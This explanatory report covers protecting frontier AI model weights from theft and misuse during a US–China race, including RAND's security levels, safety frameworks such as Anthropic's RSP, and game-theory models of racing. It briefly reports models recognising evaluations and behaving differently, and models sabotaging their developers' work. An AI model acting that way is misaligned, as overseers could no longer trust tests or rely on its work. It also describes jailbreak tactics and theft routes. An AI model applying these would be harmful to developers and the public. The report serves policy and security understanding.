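# Protection against weight theft and misuse when AI developers race

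## What model theft and misuse mean, and how protection is graded

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models try to keep outsiders from stealing the models and users from using them to cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. Both kinds of protection take money, staff and time. These companies also compete with one another, and governments increasingly treat this competition as a matter of national strategy. Such a competition becomes a race when a developer expects to lose something important if a rival reaches the same goal first. People disagree about how much protection suffers in a race and what a single developer can do about it.

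### Weights, theft and misuse

The model behind a modern chatbot is a network of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts these weights over a huge number of examples until the network performs well. People in the field use "weights" loosely for all the numbers a model learns this way. A leading model's weights take up terabytes of storage and are the product of its training data, the researchers' methods and months of computing. Developing such a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped produce.

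Running the finished model is cheap by comparison. The best-known figures come from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost at under half a cent for a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Besides the weights, a thief needs only enough computers and the model's architecture, the layout of its network. The architecture is a small piece of information that is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the weights themselves.

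A stolen copy of a model has all of the original's abilities but few of its protections. Many safeguards run on the developer's servers and are not copied with the weights, including the filter on incoming requests, the checks on who may open an account and the logs of what people ask. The model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests is stored in the weights, but whoever holds them can train the model further, and training on harmful examples can remove the habit. Bengio and colleagues describe this problem for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and they expect stolen weights to pose similar risks. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy or fix a flaw in it.

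Theft means getting hold of a model's weights, or a close imitation of them, against the developer's will. Misuse means using a model to cause harm. It can happen on a stolen copy, but it usually involves a customer using the developer's own service through a chat page or a programming interface (API). On its own service, the developer can still refuse the request, keep a record, close the account and fix the weakness for all users at once. The two problems need separate defences, because a company could guard its weights perfectly while its model helped a customer poison someone. Nevo and colleagues therefore cover only theft, not misuse through a legitimate API.

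Distillation blurs the boundary between theft and misuse. Someone trains a second model on the outputs of the first, which copies abilities without copying weights. This may require only an ordinary customer account, but the result resembles theft, and the RAND team counts it as a method of theft.

### Who might steal a model, and how

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies, and searched the public record for real attacks. They identified 38 methods of attack, which they call attack vectors, and grouped them into nine categories. Four categories are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code on the company's machines, taking over passwords and other credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks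 specific to AI, such as distillation. The other four go beyond ordinary hacking and cover eavesdropping and other access to closed networks, physical entry, the compromise of suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribing, blackmailing or planting staff. Strong protection against one category does not make up for weak protection against another, because in most cases an attacker needs only one open route.

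Attackers differ enormously in means, so the team sorted their operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers working alone |
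| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

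OC3 groups insiders (employees, contractors or partners with legitimate access) with crime syndicates, even though an insider may have no money and little hacking skill. The team put them together because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

Each class describes a kind of operation, and one government can mount more than one kind. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. The protection a developer needs against a given state therefore depends partly on how badly that state wants the model.

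The experts also scored each method for each class, from 1 (at most a 20 percent chance that a single operation succeeds) to 5 (more than 80 percent). They assumed the target had the basic security of an average technology company. Finding and exploiting a "zero-day", a software flaw the vendor does not yet know about, scored 1 for amateurs, 4 for crime syndicates and 5 for both classes of state operation. Getting a spy hired scored 1 for every class up to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Distillation scored no higher than 3 for any class, with a warning that this could change very rapidly.

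These scores are rough averages of opinion. The experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers but agreed much less about states. Nevo and colleagues thought the scores were more likely to be too low than too high, because several of the national security experts told them that the great majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### The five security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to the attacker class with the same number. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 most opportunistic professionals, SL3 crime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 most of the standard operations of leading state agencies. RAND defines each of these four levels as a system that can "likely thwart" the attack. Its definition of SL5 is weaker, requiring a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations of the most capable states.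 Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

The first two levels consist of ordinary good security practice, applied thoroughly. Staff log in with more than a password, update software promptly, and keep the weights encrypted on servers and off their laptops. SL2 does not cover threats from insiders.

SL3 starts from the assumption that the attacker already has some unexpected access. RAND's benchmark for this level lists the minimum measures. The company cuts the number of people with access to the weights, and those who remain work through an interface that makes the weights hard to copy. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company has an elite outside team attack the system and lets the team see the system's design and code. It also runs a programme to detect insider threats and keeps two independent layers of security, so that one failure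 does not expose everything.

At SL4 the company stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the critical points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, which makes theft slow because the files are so large. At a cap of one megabyte per second, a terabyte would take more than eleven days to get out. SL4 also includes confidential computing, which shields data inside the chip while the chip works on it. Staff face occasional integrity tests, the company vets its investors, and the number of independent layers of security rises to four.

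At SL5, the weights are kept on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers. Nobody has unsupervised access to the weights. The company develops its own hardware and software or buys them from an extremely reliable source, and it makes every answer take the same time so that the timing reveals no information. There are eight independent layers of security. In 2024, RAND judged that this level was not yet achievable and expected developers to need help from the national security community to reach it.

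The scale is fairly reliable for SL1 and SL2, since the experts largely agreed on what belongs there. They disagreed about fundamentals at the top, so SL4 and SL5 are best read as informed estimates. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The measures that would reduce productivity the most were also the most controversial. For example, some experts insisted that the weights could not be safe unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

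The scale also covers only weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended it to the techniques and know-how behind a model, which can leak in a short conversation. Someone who steals only the know-how still has to pay for training, while someone who steals the weights can skip that expense and may also learn some of the techniques from them.

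### Safeguards, evaluations and safety frameworks

A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops or detects people using a model to cause harm. Developers apply some safeguards during training, when they remove dangerous material from the data or teach the model to refuse certain requests. They add others to the finished model. A classifier, which is a separate model, blocks requests or answers it classes as dangerous, account checks keep some people out, and monitoring detects suspicious patterns of use. Users look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. For example, they split a harmful task into pieces that each look harmless, or ask in a language that is rare in the training data. Developers therefore use several layers of safeguards, hoping that the classifier will catch a request that gets past the refusal training. There is no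 scale like RAND's ladder for grading these safeguards, and Bengio and colleagues found that they vary widely between developers and that best practice is not yet settled.

A developer has to find out what a model can do to know how much protection it needs. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could seriously help with a catastrophic act. These evaluations often measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available. Testers may ask the model written questions, give it simulated tasks, or have specialists play the attacker and probe it freely (red-teaming). A model that completes a dangerous task clearly has the ability, but one that fails may only have lacked the right prompt. It may also have recognised the test and behaved differently, and Bengio and colleagues report that this behaviour has become more common. In 2025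 several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking the dangerous abilities it tests for to the protections it plans. These policies usually take an if-then form: if a model can meaningfully help novices make such weapons, the developer will apply stronger security and closer monitoring. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and its ASL-3 protections are the security measures and misuse safeguards it applies to models that may help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. (ASL-3 and SL3 belong to different scales.) OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, and the company commits to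 halting development at Critical until its protections meet a stated standard. Most of these commitments are voluntary, but some jurisdictions, including the European Union and California, have begun to require developers to disclose how they manage such risks.

### The margin, and how a race can shrink it

The margin is the gap between the protection a model has and the protection its abilities require. A model with no dangerous abilities has margin to spare even with SL1 security. A model that should be safe from theft by states but has only SL3 security falls short by at least one level. The margin can shrink even if a company's defences stay the same, because its next model is more capable and needs more protection. RAND's scale grades only the protection a system has. Nevo and colleagues leave open which model needs which level, writing that this depends on what the model can do and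 on whether people can already get comparable abilities elsewhere.

A race can leave a developer's security below the level of the attackers it faces. Strong security hinders research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the measures that protect know-how to become a noticeable constraint at the third level and to reshape how a company works at the fourth and fifth. A developer with a rival close behind therefore has a reason to delay them. Delay is risky because Nevo and colleagues estimate that the measures needed against the most capable attackers may take about five years to develop and install. Taking the lead may also make a developer's model a higher-priority target for some government.

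Customers put pressure on misuse safeguards. Classifiers use extra computing power, and a strict one will block some legitimate work, such as a virologist's question about a vaccine. If a competitor's product answers the question, the stricter company may lose the virologist. It can win such customers back by loosening the classifier or having it cover fewer subjects, but either change may block fewer dangerous requests.

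Testing is easy to cut short because it delays the release, and Bengio and colleagues point out that delay can lose a company market share. A shortened test leaves the model's abilities and defences unchanged, but the developer does not know how much protection the model needs, so the margin may be negative without anyone knowing. Even complete testing before release comes late for preventing theft, since the weights can be stolen as soon as training produces them.

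A developer's lead is the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival. A developer with a long lead could use some of that time for all three, but it could lose the lead in a day if that rival stole the weights.

There are three main views on what developers should do about this. One is that they should secure their models against theft by states before making them much more capable, since nobody can recall a stolen copy. Another is that no developer can hold a higher standard alone, because it would fall behind and less careful rivals would lead the field. The third is that stolen weights add little to the danger, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, as Bengio and colleagues estimate.

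## The case for securing models against states before advancing further

American AI companies often defend their speed by saying that the United States must stay ahead of China, and the Trump administration makes the same case. *Please don't win the AI race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the reasoning that whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will dominate the world, so it had better be America. People who want security to come first mostly accept that aim, but they argue that the companies are working against it because China could steal whatever they build.

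### The argument

Harjas, a writer on the forum LessWrong, puts the argument most bluntly in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (2026). Until the companies can keep out a state's hackers, Harjas writes, "it makes no sense for America to let its labs push the frontier." The reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. American developers justify their speed by the need to stay ahead of China.
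2. A lead makes AI safer only if it lasts long enough for the leader to spend some of it on safety.
3. A state that steals the best model removes the lead at once.
4. China could steal the best American models now.
5. So advancing further without security against states defeats the purpose that developers give for advancing.

A developer a year ahead of its rivals can stop for six months to test and repair a model and still be ahead. Harjas calls this burning the lead, and warns that theft would leave the companies with "no lead to burn on safety and alignment". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the same point earlier and at greater length in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks a lead of one to two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to get safety right, but he expects a lead of only one to two months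 to mean a breakneck arms race with no room for safety.

To show that China could carry out such a theft, Harjas cites a July 2026 break-in at OpenAI. As a security test, researchers at the cybersecurity start-up Hacktron took over two employees' accounts with the help of Anthropic's Claude and reached OpenAI's private code, the International Business Times reported in *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Private code is not the same as model weights, so the incident proves less than Harjas wants. Security reviews reported in December 2026, which put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, support the claim better.

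The argument starts from the developers' own justification, so it can't persuade everyone. A company that admits to racing for profit, or that wants to lead in order to set an example for the industry, can reject the first premise and carry on. The argument also leaves open what to do while security is still weak, and its supporters disagree. Harjas wants the companies to stop advancing the frontier, while Aschenbrenner wants the United States to keep racing and start a crash security programme at the same time.

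### Why automated research raises the stakes

Most stolen models would give a thief a product to use, but the thief would still need researchers, methods and computers to build a better one. Aschenbrenner conceded in 2024 that stealing GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models, would not help China much without the methods used to build it.

Whoever holds a model that can do AI research by itself can use it to develop a better successor. That successor then does the research faster, and so on, in what is called an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner says he worries most about a theft just before this process begins. China could then start its own intelligence explosion even if it had been far behind, he writes, and "any lead the US had would vanish."

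Some invented figures make the difference clearer. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and has an automated researcher that does five months' worth of ordinary research every month. If China has nothing similar, the gap grows by four months' worth of research each month. If China steals a copy and can run it on as many computers, both countries start from the same place and move at the same speed. The theft has cost the United States its eight months and all the ground it was about to gain. (A thief with fewer computers would move more slowly, which is one reason other people worry less about theft.)

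Such a theft would also endanger people who do not care which country leads. Aschenbrenner expects a Chinese government in this position to skip safety precautions and the United States to feel forced to rush as well. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short guide for people who might work on the problem, warns of a related outcome in which a state or company steals a model capable of improving itself, runs it without proper safeguards, and loses control of the superintelligence that results.

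The danger begins before a developer releases a model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on the models that companies use internally, points out that these probably include the most capable ones. Some have no safety guardrails, and some have access to the systems that train other models. A developer would very likely use an automated researcher internally for some time before releasing it to customers.

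People who hold this view think that moment is close. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned about progress towards AI that improves itself without human oversight, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

Aschenbrenner thinks guarding the weights would not be enough if the companies' unpublished techniques leaked. He thinks China could gain as much from these techniques as from a computing cluster ten times larger, and that the techniques need strong protection years before the weights do. He also thinks companies can protect them, since perhaps only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of any one breakthrough.

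### What the holders want done

Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report on securing weights, has proposed a programme for the US government to address the concern. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls for a two-to-three-year national effort led from the White House, with five areas of work.

| Area | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Software | Audit the code that AI companies depend on, rewrite or replace insecure parts, and develop ways to prove mathematically that critical software behaves as intended |
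| Hardware | Build tamper protection into standard designs, fund better confidential computing, and trace components from the factory to the data centre, including shipping routes |
| Personnel | Screen staff who handle sensitive systems, control and limit every route to the weights, and give employees a clear way to report threats to the government |
| Facilities | Study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, build small pilots that run models but do not train them, then build full-scale sites |
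| Integrated security operations | Have the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, and share intelligence about threats with the companies |

The full-scale data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, as it does some of its national laboratories. The small pilots would also serve as emergency shelters for any model that turned out, after training, to need much stronger protection than its developer had.

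Nevo wants the country to develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later which to use, an approach Nevo calls optionality. Nevo does not ask anyone to stop building, and having the tools does not in itself slow AI research, so the plan is easier to accept than Harjas's demand. But the tools protect models only once somebody uses them, and using them slows a developer down.

Nevo argues that the market will not supply this security because a company bears only a fraction of the harm from an intrusion. For example, if a foreign power hides a back door in a model for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits do not fall. A company that invests heavily in security is also at a disadvantage if its competitors do not.

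Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that to protect against a state like China, the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can access. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that she also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. In *After Mythos*, a memo for the White House, Rosen and Christopher Covino, also a former official, recommend technical standards for high-security data centres and a small pilot to find out how much it would cost to run a model under such protection. They also want the NSA to offer AI developers the same voluntary help with threat detection that it gives other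 industries.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, goes further. She sees a mismatch between what the companies say about AI's dangers and what they spend on cybersecurity, and Mehta quotes her as saying that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A requirement would directly address the competitive problem that Nevo describes, since no American company could gain on another by ignoring the requirement. The United States could model it on existing rules. RAND researchers have examined seven of the country's security compliance regimes, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, for lessons that might apply to AI.

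*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a more modest first step that companies could take themselves. They would list all the models they use internally, identify those that pose more risk than their best public model, and protect these first. At a minimum, the protection would have to defeat an OC4 attacker, the class that covers the ordinary operations of many intelligence agencies. The models that Harjas and Aschenbrenner worry about most would then have the strongest protection.

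### Whether a thief could stay level

A stolen copy of the best model soon falls behind newer ones. Rosen and Covino estimate that model performance is doubling every four months, so after a year the copy would be three doublings behind. A thief who cannot build the next model would have to steal it to keep up.

China may well manage to steal a developer's model weights. Aschenbrenner writes that intelligence agencies find dozens of unknown software flaws a year, and that these take seven years on average to come to light. A developer might therefore never learn of the theft, let alone fix the flaw that allowed it. He adds that China might win with models that are only equal to American ones, because it may be able to build data centres faster and may proceed with less caution. Theft does great damage even if the United States stays slightly ahead, since a lead of a month or two leaves no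 time for safety work.

These replies show that theft could greatly shrink a lead. The claim that theft removes the lead at once depends on the stolen model being an automated researcher, the only kind that could build its own successor. That claim was too strong for the models of 2024, as Aschenbrenner's remark about GPT-4 implies, but it becomes more plausible as models take over more of the research.

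The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes that most Chinese advances come from theft or distillation, because researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers and about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated there. A country with so many researchers could probably improve on a stolen model. It could probably also catch up without one, in which case even perfect security would preserve the American lead only until Chinese researchers repeated the work.

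### Secrecy and mistrust

Security against spies involves cleared staff, isolated buildings and close work with the NSA. A company that works this way looks a lot like a weapons programme to Chinese officials. If they cannot tell what is happening inside, they may assume the worst and speed up their own work, which would make the race more dangerous.

Some of this mistrust exists already. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not accuse anyone of using them against China. The companies had announced both models publicly, so Chen was alarmed by the models' abilities, not their secrecy. One official's article is limited evidence, but it gives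 little reason to think weaker security would reassure him.

Secrecy could do more harm to a future agreement. *Contain and verify*, a LessWrong post, proposes a treaty under which both countries would limit their development of AI and check that the other was keeping to the limits. Inspectors would need some information from developers to do this. A developer can guard its weights and still publish its test results or let inspectors count its chips, so guarding weights seems compatible with a treaty. Aschenbrenner also wants to hide research ideas, which is harder to reconcile with one. He cites the physicist Leo Szilard, who urged colleagues to keep their work on nuclear fission from the Nazis, and says that most of them resisted and that secrecy came just in time. In making this comparison, he assumes that China is already an enemy, while critics fear that secrecy will make it one.

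Another worry is domestic. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the US government to take charge of AI security whether or not people approve, and warns that trusting it blindly could leave the most advanced AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees.

### Waiting while rivals advance

The most serious objection to this argument is that if the United States stopped advancing until its models were secure against states, it could lose the lead it had stopped to protect. Arnold (2025) writes in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that such security takes years to build. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives one reason: it is hard to protect a model while large numbers of untrusted people are using it. Rosen and Covino put China only seven to eight months behind.

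China shows little sign of pausing AI development. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes a November 2026 article in the Communist Party's theory journal that warned an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival but did not call for slowing down. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Presidents Trump and Xi did agree that month on "joint guardrails" for AI, but neither side has given much detail.

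On Harjas's assumptions, the United States would lose less by waiting than it seems. If China can take whatever American companies build, each American advance also moves China forward, and a pause would slow both countries. This holds only to the extent that China depends on American models. If the Asia Society is right about the strength of Chinese research, China would keep advancing through an American pause, though perhaps more slowly. Harjas's conclusion therefore depends most on how much of China's progress comes from the American frontier, and estimates of that differ widely.

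Aschenbrenner accepts that it would be terrible to have to choose between handing superintelligence to China and risking the lead by waiting for security, so he wants companies to start securing their models early enough to avoid that choice. He thinks they would lose less time by tightening security step by step than by adopting extreme measures all at once in a crisis, and that a protected lead at 90 percent of full speed is better than having no lead. Nevo's programme follows the same logic. Harjas's condition would also be easier to meet if it applied only to automated researchers, so that companies could keep improving ordinary models but would not build an automated researcher until they could protect it. They would have to agree on what counts as an automated researcher, which is difficult when models take over research gradually.

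It is also uncertain whether anyone can reach the required standard. US officials suspect that hackers tied to China breached several government agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). If the government cannot keep such attackers out of its own systems, developers required to secure their models before advancing might never be able to advance. Aschenbrenner admits that the government's record is imperfect but sees no alternative. A security expert told him that even after an all-out private effort to protect the weights, China could probably steal them if that were its top priority, and that only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below ten percent. This is one unnamed person's estimate, and RAND's experts were also divided on the question.

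The kind of requirement Neuberger wants would at least make all American companies wait. Without one, if a single company stopped, China could steal from its American competitors at the frontier instead.

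## The case that one developer cannot hold a higher standard alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, argues that the risk to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If a careful developer paused to improve its protections while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic therefore stopped promising to meet, whatever its rivals do, the standard it thinks the whole industry needs.

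Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, repeats the argument almost unchanged. It was still current in mid-November, when Zinner examined it for a newsletter in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In both versions, Anthropic admits that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, but calls it likely enough to prepare for.

### Whether restraint by one developer can backfire

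Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between holding a high standard of protection and racing. The numbers below are invented. They show what each company gains from each outcome and, in the last column, the chance that a model from either company causes a catastrophe.

| A | B | A's gain | B's gain | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | 8 | 8 | 2% |
| Holds | Races | 2 | 10 | 6% |
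| Races | Holds | 10 | 2 | 6% |
| Races | Races | 4 | 4 | 10% |

A gains more by racing whether B holds (10 rather than 8) or races (4 rather than 2). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 4 each, although each would have got 8 if both had held. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it explains why a company might cut protections that it would like everyone to keep.

Anthropic makes the stronger claim that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. In the table, however, A lowers the total risk from 10 percent to 6 by holding alone, because a developer adds five percentage points if it races and one if it holds. A's restraint would backfire only if it caused B's contribution to rise from five points to more than nine. That might happen if B had been relying on A's safety research, or if A lost the influence to get good laws passed. Anthropic gives reasons of this kind but does not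 estimate how large the effect would be.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out a fuller model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s*. If the AI is unsafe, every team's payoff is 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, meaning how much the teams mind losing to one another. When *e* is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster caused by unsafe AI.

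Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by an amount *d*. The follower gets *s*₂ on average if it wins and (1 − *e*)*s*₁ if the leader wins, so it is willing to cut its own safety until *s*₂ = (1 − *e*)*s*₁. The leader only needs to be fast enough to stay in front, so it can choose *s*₁ = *s*₂ + *d*. Together, these equations give *s*₁ = *d*/*e*, the lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's AI has only a 20 percent chance of being safe. If a thief wiped out the lead, that chance would fall to zero, which is the fear behind Harjas's argument about burning the lead.

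The three researchers found that extra teams can raise the danger, especially when cutting safety does more than skill to decide who wins. With more teams, the top two are usually closer in capability. The researchers were surprised to find that the danger also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. The figures below follow from their equations when enmity is full and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

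| Average chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 50% | 80% |
| Every team knows every capability | 67% | 83% |

If a team knows it is just behind, it can see that a small cut in safety would win the race, and the leader has to respond. Without knowing how close its rivals are, the team can't tell whether the same cut would make any difference. This complicates the case for asking developers to publish more, because competitors can use a report on a model's abilities to judge how close they are. Publishing details of protections need not help them do this.

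The same equations count against Anthropic's argument in one respect. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.1 with full enmity, and decides to be completely safe whatever happens. The follower can now win with a safety level just under 0.9, so the chance of disaster falls from 90 percent to slightly over 10. The leader loses the race, but the world is much safer. This happens because every team in the model fears disaster and cuts safety only as far as it must to win. (With more than two teams the relief would be smaller, since the others would still be racing each other.)

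A lone pause is most likely to backfire if the other developers would be careless even without pressure, for example because they think the danger is exaggerated. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. To the extent that such pressure makes developers careless, one that slows down relieves some of the pressure on its rivals.

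### What Anthropic promises alone and what it asks of everyone

Version 3.4 covers four kinds of dangerous ability. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do whatever its competitors do, and what it recommends for every leading developer.

| Ability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Show that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights |
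| Replacing the few experts who could develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on early detection | Show the same for well-funded groups, probably with security near SL4 |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model that people rely on heavily | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour and on how the company monitors it | Show that the model will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
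| Automating research, starting with AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test models for misalignment, and publish risk reports with outside review | Show the same even for teams backed by leading states, probably with security near SL4, and stop any insider, including the chief executive, from misusing the model |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard by itself for known weapons and for sabotage. It does not say the same for new weapons or automated research. For those it recommends SL4, a level above where recent reviews placed the company.

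The gap matters now because Anthropic says it has reached the threshold for automated research. One way to reach it is for AI to double the rate of progress. Zinner reports that Anthropic made the declaration on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic based it on the company's overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, and did not claim that any current model had reached the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already done so in July, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

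An appendix to the policy adds three commitments that depend on competitors:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
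- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
- **A competitor has a better protection.** Anthropic could copy it at a similar or lower cost. It will then make a significant effort to match the protection but will not necessarily delay anything.

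Few of these conditions are likely to hold. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts a passage in which Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Clear evidence of a lasting lead will therefore be hard to find. One careless competitor with a sufficiently capable model is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment to match the others. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, points out that the appendix leaves out the case he considers most likely, a strong competitor with worse protections. He presumes that Anthropic would carry on as long as it thought itself sufficiently better than that competitor.

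OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have clauses about competitors. In its Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, OpenAI reserves the right to lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to them. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, also revised in 2025, is looser. Google DeepMind writes that some protections do much less good unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on what other developers do.

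OpenAI starts from a high standard and lists the conditions for lowering it. Anthropic starts from its own plans and would do more in three situations. OpenAI's approach gives outsiders more to check, since the company has to announce that it is lowering the standard, whereas Anthropic can stay at its lower standard by finding that none of the three situations applies. The least careful competitor can affect what all three companies do, so a single reckless release could weaken protection at several of them.

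### How the commitments loosened

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, was much stricter. It committed the company to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

Anthropic's changelog shows the company loosening its commitments in steps. In October 2024 it replaced specific lists of safeguards with more general requirements. It also extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had made its teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. It dropped a commitment to protect its less capable models against distillation, saying these models were not yet dangerous. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each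 new level before reaching the level below.

Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections, to Claude Opus 4. The security standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled staff working for a foreign government, from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised, a change Anthropic called a minor revision to a footnote.

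Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two dangers the standard was meant to address. The danger from weapons comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and the company thought a jailbreak that works on almost any request was more likely to cause this than a theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they would not change the risk much. The danger from automated research, at the level the standard covered, came mainly from a model sabotaging the company's work from inside, which does not require stealing weights.

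This reasoning is plausible for an insider who keeps the model or sells it to one buyer. It is weaker for one who posts the weights online, since a single theft would then give everyone a copy. It also does not cover a state that recruits an employee to catch up. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so Anthropic's standard is lower on this point.

Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, made the largest change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this with the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry. It also stopped listing in advance the controls that future models would need, which Anthropic had found too rigid. The new version covers insider threats again. Anthropic now recommends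 that developers of automated researchers across the industry guard against even malicious employees with the highest level of access, but in its own plan it promises only to log development work and look for suspicious behaviour.

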